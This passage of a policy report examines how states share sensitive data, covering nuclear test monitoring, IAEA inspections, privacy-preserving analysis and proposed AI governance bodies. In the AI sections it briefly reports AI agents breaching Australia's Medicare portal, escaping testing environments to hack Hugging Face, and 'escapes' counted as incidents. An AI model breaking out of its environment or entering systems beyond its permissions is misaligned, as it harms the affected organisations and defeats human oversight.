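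The study measured how well the station sites represent the Arctic, not the value of the readings scientists lost. Some Russian stations may have been producing little data. Still, satellites cannot measure carbon deep in frozen soil, and new stations in Canada or Alaska could only partly replace those in Siberia's forests. Russia's weather stations, by contrast, have kept sending readings through WMO, which did not expel the country.

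### Which protections have worked?

| Protection | Has a real loss tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies | Partly, with the US emissions inventory | Outsiders published a finished document but could not require the next one |
| Several funders | Yes, at WHO | Flu shipments recovered, but the overall budget fell by about a fifth |
| Overlapping instruments | Yes, by the announced end of the sea-ice data | The daily record continued with Japanese measurements |
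| Links between agencies | Yes, in the flu network | CDC took part again after WHO membership ended in American eyes |

Archives in Europe and Japan hold copies of GenBank's records, so the existing sequences would probably survive an American withdrawal. Those archives have never had to take over GenBank's users and new submissions at short notice, so it is unclear whether they could.

Overlapping instruments have the best record so far, but they are expensive and someone has to build them years in advance. Links between agencies cost much less and can survive a political withdrawal, as the flu network did, although American participation was disrupted at first. A government can still tell its scientists not to use these links, as the restrictions during the Ebola outbreak showed. Having several funders offers little protection if they all tie their money to their own priorities.

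Longer notice would also help. The climate convention gives other members a year to prepare for a departure, whereas users of the sea-ice data initially had less than a week. Agencies could write a notice period like the convention's into their data agreements, along with a promise to keep the old instrument running beside its replacement. A government determined to stop sharing data could break these commitments, but they might have prevented the sea-ice cut-off, which seems to have been an administrative decision that officials reversed once users objected.

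## Can states pool data without giving up control of them?

States might withhold or withdraw less data if they could share it without handing over control. Some of the best evidence comes from nuclear monitoring, where governments have pooled measurements for over two decades despite trusting each other very little on the subject.

### Sensors that watch for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 178 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026), but it cannot take effect until nine more specified states ratify it. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring network. At the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and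 gases.

Under the test ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023), each host state owns and operates its own monitoring stations. A station uses a private key to compute a digital signature, a code that it attaches to its readings. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one reading. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended this method for treaties with many members. If stations and members shared one secret key instead, any state that could check the data could also forge them, and an accused state could claim that the evidence against it was forged.

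A digital signature can't show whether somebody interfered with the sensor before it took the reading. *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that many stations cover overlapping areas, which helps because a state that altered its own record of an explosion could not alter its neighbours' records.

The signed data reach Vienna within seconds. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that software then works out which signals came from the same event and sends members lists of events after one, four and six hours. Analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Radioactive evidence arrives later because the wind may take days or weeks to carry it to a station. Every member can get the raw data and the bulletins free of charge.

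The centre reports where and when an event happened and how large it was, and it screens out events that look natural. The treaty leaves the final judgement on whether a test took place to the member states. One reason is that seismic waves can suggest an explosion but can't reliably show that it was nuclear. The arrangement also helps politically, because a verdict from the centre would accuse a member of breaking the treaty, and many governments would hesitate to host stations for an organisation with that power. States may also have satellite images or intelligence that they would not give to the centre. The drawback is that a state without its own seismologists lacks the means to judge, so the CTBTO offers training and software.

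### North Korea's tests and two disputes

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, including the first, when only about 60% of it was operating. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and CTBTO (2013) give these details for the first three:

| Test | Stations that recorded it | Estimated area of the blast | Radioactive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
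| October 2006 | More than 20 seismic | 880 square km | Xenon gas in northern Canada two weeks later |
| May 2009 | More than 60 seismic | 265 square km | None |
| February 2013 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | 181 square km | Xenon gas in Japan and Russia, nearly two months later |

The smaller areas matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, and the 2006 estimate was only just within that limit. CTBTO (2017) reports that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection of the largest test, in September 2017, and that analysts later raised its magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1.

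Proving that an explosion was nuclear has been harder. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained over 99.9% of the radioactive material from that test, and notes that the blast could have been a conventional explosion made to look nuclear. Few people doubted that it was nuclear, because North Korea had announced a test, but the evidence has to be stronger when the accused state denies testing.

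In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that American officials put its magnitude at about 2.75. CTBTO (2026) responded that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can currently identify tests equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the first statement to reject the charge, but the network can't rule out an explosion that small. The test-ban treaty would allow 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to send inspectors, but it is not in force.

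Host states can also switch their stations off. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, data stopped arriving from several of Russia's seven radionuclide stations. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two were transmitting five days after the accident, and that two more resumed within the following week. Russia told the CTBTO that it had network problems, but a deputy foreign minister also called transmission "strictly voluntary". A state can therefore take part for years and still withhold its data when others most want them, although the gap attracts attention.

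### Inspectors who keep secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors measure the material inside nuclear plants, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces for dust that may contain particles of enriched uranium. This information could help a commercial competitor or a bomb-maker. Rules reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbid IAEA staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information. Other governments mostly receive the agency's conclusions rather than its measurements.

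Confidentiality does not extend to breaches. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that inspectors must report non-compliance to the director-general, who must tell the agency's 35-member board. The next step is not automatic, because the board's members are governments and they vote. If the board agrees that there was non-compliance, it must inform all the agency's member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

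Iran shows what happens when a state refuses access. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites since. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Action there is unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says that the damage makes safe access impossible and that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By November the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remained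 unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

The CTBTO can share raw data with everyone because a seismic record reveals little except earthquakes and explosions. The IAEA can't share its raw records this way because they also describe how nuclear plants work. A system for sharing health or AI data would be in the IAEA's position more often than the CTBTO's.

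Both organisations also measure physical traces that are hard to hide. A government can't stop a shock wave at its border, and cleaning every particle of uranium from a building is very difficult. Case counts in a ministry's database and the logs of an AI company leave no such trace abroad. This is a serious problem for proposals to model an AI agency on the IAEA.

### Four ways to limit what others receive

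Technical tools can let outsiders use data without holding all of them. But a tool that protects privacy may not resolve a sovereignty objection, because a government may want to control who uses its data, or to share in the benefits, even if nobody's privacy is at risk.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Does it meet a sovereignty objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Sensitive details, until someone receives them | Time for approval | Partly, if the state decides each request |
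| Secure room | Records that users can study but not copy | Time for approval and for checking results | Largely, if the state runs the room |
| Federated analysis | Records that stay with their holder | Long preparation and less detail | Largely, except for claims to benefits |
| Secure aggregation | Each participant's own figure | Knowledge of where the cases are | Hardly, because it mainly provides secrecy |

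#### Tiered access

The simplest approach is to give different people different amounts of detail. The European Genome-phenome Archive, for example, lets anyone read descriptions of its studies, but a researcher who wants an individual's genetic data must apply to a committee that the original data holder chose. GISAID uses a lighter version of this approach, requiring users to register and accept its conditions.

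For an outbreak, a ministry could publish daily counts by district, give other health agencies ages and dates of illness, and release full records only to a named team. The public counts would involve no delay. The full records are the weak point because the team gets a copy and only a contract stops it from passing them on, so the ministry decides whether to release them but has little control afterwards.

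#### Secure rooms

A secure room prevents copying. It was once a locked room with a computer, and is now usually a remote system. An approved analyst logs in, works on the records and asks to take out a table or chart. Staff check that the result doesn't identify anyone before they release it.

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, now uses an online platform of this kind for researchers in many countries. The European Union is building a larger system under its health data regulation, and most of the regulation's research provisions apply from March 2029. Researchers will be able to apply for records from several member states and analyse them in secure environments, taking out only results that contain no personal data. A national authority will normally have three months to decide on an application and can take three more. That is acceptable for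 research on long-term illness but far too slow for the first weeks of an outbreak, so governments would have to approve emergency teams and their research questions in advance.

A state's control over its data depends as much on where the server is as on how secure it is. Records of Ugandan patients on a secure server in London might stay private, but British courts would have authority over the server and Uganda could not switch it off. If Uganda ran the server, it could see each request, refuse it or end someone's access, but it would need staff and computing power that many poorer states lack.

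#### Federated analysis

In federated analysis, the records stay where they are. A coordinator sends the same program to every data holder, and each holder runs it on its own records and sends back only the results. The holders first have to store their data in a common format, or the program will count different things in different places.

The Global Vaccine Data Network used this approach to look for rare side effects of COVID-19 vaccines among 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. The sites compared the number of cases of each condition with the number expected from earlier years. After a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, they found 69 cases of a rare blood clot in the brain, when they would have expected about 21. A small country on its own might have seen only one or two cases, too few to learn anything from. The network measured the danger well, but its results appeared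 in 2024, about three years after doctors and national regulators first noticed the clots.

Analysing records where they are held can be faster than pooling them. In the spring of 2020, a consortium of 96 hospitals in five countries analysed laboratory results from 27,584 COVID-19 patients without pooling their records. The hospitals already used one of two common data formats, which helped. A related method, federated learning, trains an AI model by sending versions of the model between sites. Twenty institutions around the world used it to predict which COVID-19 patients would need oxygen. On a standard measure of accuracy, their joint model did about 16% better on average than the models each site trained alone.

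Federated analysis largely satisfies a state's claim to authority over data on its territory, because the data holder can refuse any query. But it doesn't determine who profits from the results. If a company uses them to design a drug, a country that supplied the records gains no right to the drug unless a contract grants one.

Another problem is that data holders often suppress any count below five to protect patients' privacy. If three countries each had three cases of an unknown pneumonia, all three would report a blank, and the coordinator would miss a cluster of nine.

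#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation can reveal that total without revealing each state's count. Suppose three states have 12, 30 and 7 cases. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second states choose 5, the second and third choose 11, and the first and third choose 4.

| State | True count | Masks | Number it sends |
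|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| Second | 30 | − 5 + 11 | 36 |
| Third | 7 | − 11 − 4 | −8 |
| Total | 49 | 0 | 49 |

The coordinator adds 21, 36 and −8 and gets the true total, 49, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It can't recover the first state's 12 from the 21 without knowing the masks. Real systems draw masks from a very large range, since small ones like these would reveal a count's rough size.

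The method cannot reveal a false count. If the second state hid its outbreak by entering 3 instead of 30, it would send 9, and the total would be 22. Nothing about the 9 would look suspicious. A digital signature wouldn't help, because it would prove only that the second state sent the 9. The coordinator would need outside evidence, such as infected travellers, and that is harder to use without a published national figure to compare it with.

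Secrecy also has limits when few states take part. Once the total is public, the first and third states can together subtract their 12 and 7 from 49 and learn that the second has 30. If the third state's message never arrives, the other two messages add up to 57 instead of 42, because its masks no longer cancel. More elaborate versions can recover from this, but they require extra messages.

Cross-border use in health is still small in scale. In a pilot published in 2024, hospitals in Munich and Rome used a related technique, secure multiparty computation, to study radiotherapy for tumours of the adrenal gland. Each hospital contributed data on 24 patients, and together they calculated a median survival of 19 months without showing each other any records. The pilot showed that the method could work under European privacy law, but it covered far fewer patients than a worldwide outbreak would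 involve.

For outbreak warning, the biggest drawback of secure aggregation is that nobody can tell from a total of 49 where to send help. It is better suited to questions such as how many hospital beds a region has left, which governments may want to answer together but not individually. It does little for a state that objects to how others will use the total.

### Could governments exchange AI incident reports this way?

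There is clearly demand for a confidential exchange. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. It ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would benefit less directly from this recommendation than from the ones on testing and audits.

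AI companies have already started sharing information among themselves. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information on threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Governments are not part of that agreement, but Singapore's proposed pilot would include them.

The United States encourages pilots to report near misses by letting them send accounts to NASA, which removes names before publishing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Reporting to NASA is also safer because it has no power to punish airlines. An AI exchange could send reports to a similar body without enforcement powers. However, removing a company's name would protect less than removing a pilot's, because only a few companies make the most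 capable models and a technical description might identify one of them.

Cybersecurity teams use a form of tiered access called the Traffic Light Protocol. A red label restricts a warning to named recipients, amber to their organisations and sometimes their clients, green to the wider security community, and clear lets anyone publish it. After its breach of the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have used a red message to tell Australia which server the agent entered, when and how, and a green one to warn other governments about the type of flaw. The agent's full logs could have stayed in a secure room at OpenAI for Australian investigators to examine. This would protect most trade secrets and take almost no time. However, the labels depend on trust, since nothing physically prevents a recipient from forwarding a red message.

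Secure aggregation would not have helped Australia, which needed to know about one server. It could help with near misses that look minor in isolation. If five companies recorded 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2 escapes by AI agents in a month, they could publish the total of 12 without revealing which company had 4. If the total had been 3 the month before, governments would know that something had changed, but not what it was.

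A company could leave incidents out under any of these arrangements, just as a state can send a false count under secure aggregation. Some chips can produce a signed record of which program they ran, much as a CTBTO station signs its readings. The specialists in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked such hardware fourth in importance, as a way to protect model weights and other sensitive components. It could also make a company's logs more credible. But the company could still run an agent on other chips, and no sensor in a neighbouring country would record it.

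## Which new international bodies have been proposed?

Secure rooms, signed records and confidential exchanges need an organisation to run them. Some scholars have proposed new bodies or reforms that would cover many global risks, while recent proposals from governments, companies and scientists have focused on AI.

### An agency that rents data

In *Could a Global “Wicked Problems Agency” Incentivize Data Sharing?*, Aaronson (2023) proposed an international agency that would pay companies, charities and governments for the use of their data. Wicked problems, such as climate change and terrorism, are problems that nobody knows how to solve without creating others.

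Data holders would search their records and list any data that might help explain a problem that crosses borders. Scientists at the agency would examine the data, rent whatever looked useful and analyse it on cloud servers, protecting it from theft and tampering. The holders would keep control of their data and receive rent and some good publicity. States would also benefit from the agency's analysis and training courses. Aaronson prefers renting to compulsion partly because a modelling study found that forced sharing increases competition but makes the original collector less keen to innovate.

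She cites OECD estimates that sharing public and private data could be worth 1% to 2.5% of GDP, though she treats such figures cautiously. Even a small fraction of that would justify an agency, but she does not say who would fund it. Wealthy governments are the obvious candidates, but each would have a reason to leave the funding to the others, as several did with polio eradication.

Setting the rent would also be difficult. The agency's staff can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and showing it to them gives away some of the data's value. Some holders may not know what data they have. Aaronson quotes an admission in a leaked Facebook document that the company lacked "an adequate level of control" over how its systems used data.

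Renting works better for large existing collections, such as phone-location records or crop surveys, than for warnings. In the reporting model, a government facing a trade loss of 100 and a one-in-five chance of exposure needed help worth more than 76 before it would report an outbreak. Rent based on the research value of a few case reports would probably fall far short of that, and the agency can't rent a report that the government denies having. Aaronson accepts that her proposed agency could not end hoarding or stop governments from treating data as a national asset. She also leaves national security aside, although it is one of the main reasons states withhold data about dangerous technology.

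### Five steps for catastrophic risks

Rhodes and Kemp first published their survey of catastrophic-risk governance in 2019, before COVID-19. It covers eight hazards, and the attention each gets has little to do with its likelihood. Space agencies share asteroid data openly and have a working warning system. Super-volcanic eruptions are far more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts (about one every 17,000 years, compared with one every several hundred thousand), but no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. Contributors to a shared database on volcanic unrest can withhold new data for two years.

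Rhodes and Kemp suggest five steps:

| Step | What it would involve | Why states might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Find policies that address several risks | Comparing existing treaties and programmes | More protection for the same money |
| Study how causes and hazards interact | Research on tipping points and on problems such as inequality | Earlier notice of danger |
| Explore "tail risk treaties" | Duties that grow quickly when a warning sign appears | Little to pay unless the danger materialises |
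| Look for conflicts between policies | Perhaps a coordinating body for the whole UN system | Fewer contradictory rules |
| Strengthen the UN's foresight and oversight | Staff who look across all the risks | Analysis that small states can't produce |

Rhodes and Kemp do not estimate what these steps would cost. Much of the work is research, which universities and foundations could fund. Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey for one such foundation, the Global Challenges Foundation. A coordinating body or a foresight office would need money from governments, and they note that international organisations are already short of funds.

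Tail risk treaties are the most original idea. They would work like insurance, with members agreeing now to duties that take effect only if, say, an ice sheet begins to collapse. Similarly, manufacturers' 20% commitment under the planned PABS system would apply only in a pandemic emergency.

A government has another reason to hide its own figures if they could trigger the duties. If reporting an outbreak brought new duties costing 50 on top of the trade loss of 100, the help needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise from 76 to 116. Such treaties should therefore rely on signs that outsiders can measure, like satellite readings of ice.

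### One agency or several?

The best argument for a single agency is that small governments can't keep up with many separate ones. Rhodes and Kemp point out that each new forum puts poorer states at a disadvantage and makes conflicting rules more likely. If a country sent one diplomat to eight bodies that each met for a week three times a year, the meetings alone would take up about half of the diplomat's working year. Some dangers also concern more than one agency. If an AI model helps somebody design a virus, both health officials and AI specialists need to know.

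But different data need different levels of secrecy. Weather services publish air-pressure readings within minutes, while nuclear inspectors must keep their measurements of enrichment plants confidential. An agency that held both would need separate departments with separate rules, which would bring back much of the complexity.

A single agency would also be more vulnerable to a country's withdrawal than separate agencies are. The United States stopped paying WHO and gave notice that it would leave the climate convention, but it stayed in the weather data exchange. If one organisation had run all three, the United States might have stayed for the forecasts, or it might have left and stopped sharing its weather data.

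Common standards could provide many of the benefits of a merger at much less expense. Agencies could use the same event numbers, time stamps and confidentiality labels, and each country could have one contact point for all of them. A ministry could then send a single report to both WHO and an AI body. Standards alone would not make anyone responsible for looking across all the risks, so a small foresight office at the UN could still be worth creating.

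### Scientific panels and company secrets

In AI, scientific assessment has advanced furthest. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. The UN General Assembly later created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report. Many people compare such efforts with the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

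| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 195 member governments, and scientists who write the reports | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries and international bodies | 40 experts from all five UN regions |
| Output | Six full assessments since 1988 | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | A first report in July 2026 and a brief on AI agents in September |
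| Can it demand unpublished company data? | No | No | No |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown. Experts decide the wording of the AI reports. The co-chairs of the UN panel, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which should help keep the two consistent but gives one scientist an unusual amount of influence.

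The IPCC can work without confidential company data because much of its evidence is public, and scientists can check one temperature record against others. Experts on AI often depend on what developers choose to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel described the attack in its September brief, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is fast for an international panel, but the panel could describe the attack only because it had become public. The panel cannot require a company to disclose an incident that nobody else has noticed.

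The panel wrote that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI but may have to act before that evidence is clear. It estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grows three to eight times between annual reports. If the panel took seven years over an assessment, roughly the gap between the IPCC's last two, the length would double 12 to 21 times in the meantime.

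The UN panel is also less secure than the IPCC because its mandate lasts three years. It presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN members that is due to be held only once more, in New York in May 2027.

### The leaders' call for an AI institution

A scientific panel can describe what is known but can't check whether companies or states keep their promises. On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. They also wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents.

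*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc noted the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), although Britain's prime minister had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

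Britain, France and Japan later moved somewhat closer to the leaders' call. In November they signed the Paris Declaration, published by Government.nl, which mentions the call among the efforts it builds on. The declaration supports independent testing but puts national authorities in charge of oversight, and it does not propose a new institution with powers of its own.

The call does not specify who would pay for the institution, what the thresholds would be or whether inspectors could enter a company's offices. Countries without advanced AI companies would have good reason to join, because the leaders want every region to have access to trusted testing. The United States and China would gain mainly from knowing more about each other.

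The absence of the United States and China matters a great deal for verification. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The countries that signed the call share the remaining roughly 10% with the rest of the world. An institution set up to monitor large training runs could cover most of them if the United States and China joined, but could do little without them.

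### What the United States and China want

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

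US domestic policy is consistent with this. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. It explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should do with that access beyond identifying which models it covers. Since the US government does not require its own companies to submit to testing, it is unlikely to let an international agency require it.

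The United States still accepts some international cooperation on AI. It has agreed to a direct channel with China for AI incidents, and in June it wrote a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries, though the statement focused on economic growth. The United States seems to prefer agreements that it can shape and leave easily.

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN-centred system with equal access to AI for all countries. Experts from Chinese companies, universities and state bodies contributed, along with some from abroad, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the work. The paper criticises export controls as "zero-sum" thinking that makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. China has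 an obvious interest in that argument because American controls limit its supply of advanced chips.

China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to work together on innovation, which could attract states that want computing power and training more than safety rules. Nothing in that description suggests that its staff would inspect Chinese AI companies.

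The two governments have different attitudes to the UN, but neither has offered to let an international body examine its most advanced models. China's approach is more compatible with creating an international institution, but that institution would still provide little information if it could not check anything.

### Joint alerts and emergency response

Proposals for handling emergencies are more modest and have more support from industry. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that four experts and executives addressed the same Security Council meeting. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted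 countries to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security, and proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, went furthest. He suggested that companies might have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Those records would help other defenders most, but they could also show attackers what worked. Each executive's position fits their company's interests, since Hugging Face's business depends on openness, while OpenAI and Anthropic have secrets to protect.

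Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) has the most detailed plan. Governments would name one contact point each, agree on how to classify incidents and which details to record, set up secure channels for alerts and joint response, and practise together. Microsoft would make reports compulsory only for defined critical incidents, and give legal or other protection to people who share near misses and warning signs.

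Exercises are cheap and could be very useful. A single practice alert would probably have shown Australia that it had no dedicated contact point for a warning like OpenAI's about the Medicare breach.

An alert helps less if nobody can stop the system causing the harm. In the Paris Declaration, developers promise to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Under these proposals, an emergency body could ask a company to shut down a model but could not order it to. Once a model's weights can be downloaded, there may be no company that can shut down every copy.

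Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. Governments adopted the 2005 health regulations after SARS, which fits this argument. Microsoft replies that governments should not wait for a crisis. Both may be right, because governments can justify contact points and common forms without a crisis, and these would be ready if a crisis made a stronger agreement possible.

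### Do climate, nuclear and aviation bodies offer good models?

Supporters of AI institutions often point to the IPCC, the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets safety standards for air travel, as models. How well each one fits depends on the data and on what members get from taking part.

| | Climate | Nuclear | Aviation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
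| What can outsiders measure? | Temperatures, gas levels, large leaks | Explosions, uranium particles, material in declared plants | Wreckage, flight recordings, radar tracks | Models they can test, and the size of data centres |
| Who holds the data? | Governments, scientists and some companies | Governments and plant operators | Airlines, manufacturers and governments | Mostly companies |
| How fast does the danger develop? | Over decades | Weeks to years to make a bomb | Seconds in a crash, years for a design fault | Months for new abilities, minutes to days for an incident |
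| What do members gain? | Forecasts and shared evidence | Civil nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | Access to foreign airports, and lessons from crashes | Warnings, help with testing and perhaps market access |

The IPCC is a suitable model for scientific assessment, except that it is slow and relies on published evidence. It was never meant to issue alerts, so it is a poor model for handling emergencies.

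The nuclear model is more useful for verification than critics sometimes allow. Advanced chips are a little like enriched uranium, since few companies can make them and large numbers of them need buildings and power equipment that satellites can see. But counting chips does not show what they are running. A stolen AI model also fits on a few storage drives and, unlike uranium, can be copied. The IAEA could offer its members civil nuclear technology in exchange for inspections. An AI agency would need something comparable to offer, and the companies that own the best models have not offered to supply it.

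Aviation is the closest match for incident reporting. Under ICAO's rules, the country where a plane crashes must promptly notify the countries where the plane was registered and built, and they can take part in the investigation. For AI, the developer or its government would often have to notify the country where the incident happened. Australia did not know that an agent had entered its Medicare portal, so only OpenAI, or the US government if OpenAI had told it, could have sent the first notice.

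States also have a strong reason to meet aviation standards, because other countries can refuse flights from a state whose safety oversight is poor. Governance researchers have proposed a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify national regulators and members would refuse AI products from countries without certification. The European Union and the other signatories of the leaders' call are a large enough market to make the threat of exclusion credible. Import bans would do less to control AI systems that companies use only internally, such as the agent that breached Medicare, and the United States might retaliate against countries that shut out its products.

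### Objections and replies

An international body that tests models or reads incident logs would attract spies. If they stole a model's weights, nobody could get them back. Supporters answer that the body would rarely need to hold such material. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only the non-sensitive results of their tests, and inspectors could examine a model on the developer's own premises. This is a good answer for testing, but inspectors would still leave knowing a model's weaknesses. The IAEA's experience suggests that strict confidentiality rules can make that risk acceptable to most states, although none has had to show inspectors anything as easy to copy as an AI model.

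Powerful states might also take control of the body or keep it weak. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the largest machines' computing power, and each could demand a veto as a condition of joining. Russia told the Security Council that each country should decide on its own AI controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A consensus rule protects small states from large ones, but it also lets any member block a decision.

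Companies could also have too much influence. The AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-linked group of about 44 members that first met in July 2026, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The UN panel's regional balance may be a partial safeguard, but it does not solve the problem if all the members depend on information from the same few companies.

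Treaties are slow, and governments have already spent years on the PABS annex. Amodei therefore suggests starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments can also begin work before a treaty takes effect, as they did with the nuclear test-ban network. But that network had money and a clear technical task from the start, which the proposed AI institution does not yet have.

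Finally, a new body may duplicate existing ones. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments discussed AI at a G7 summit, the UN's Global Dialogue, two other UN-linked meetings in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai. The leaders who signed the September call said UN members should build on existing mechanisms, but they did not name any that should close or merge. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. A poor country may benefit more from having an engineer at home who can act on a warning than from sending a diplomat to another forum.
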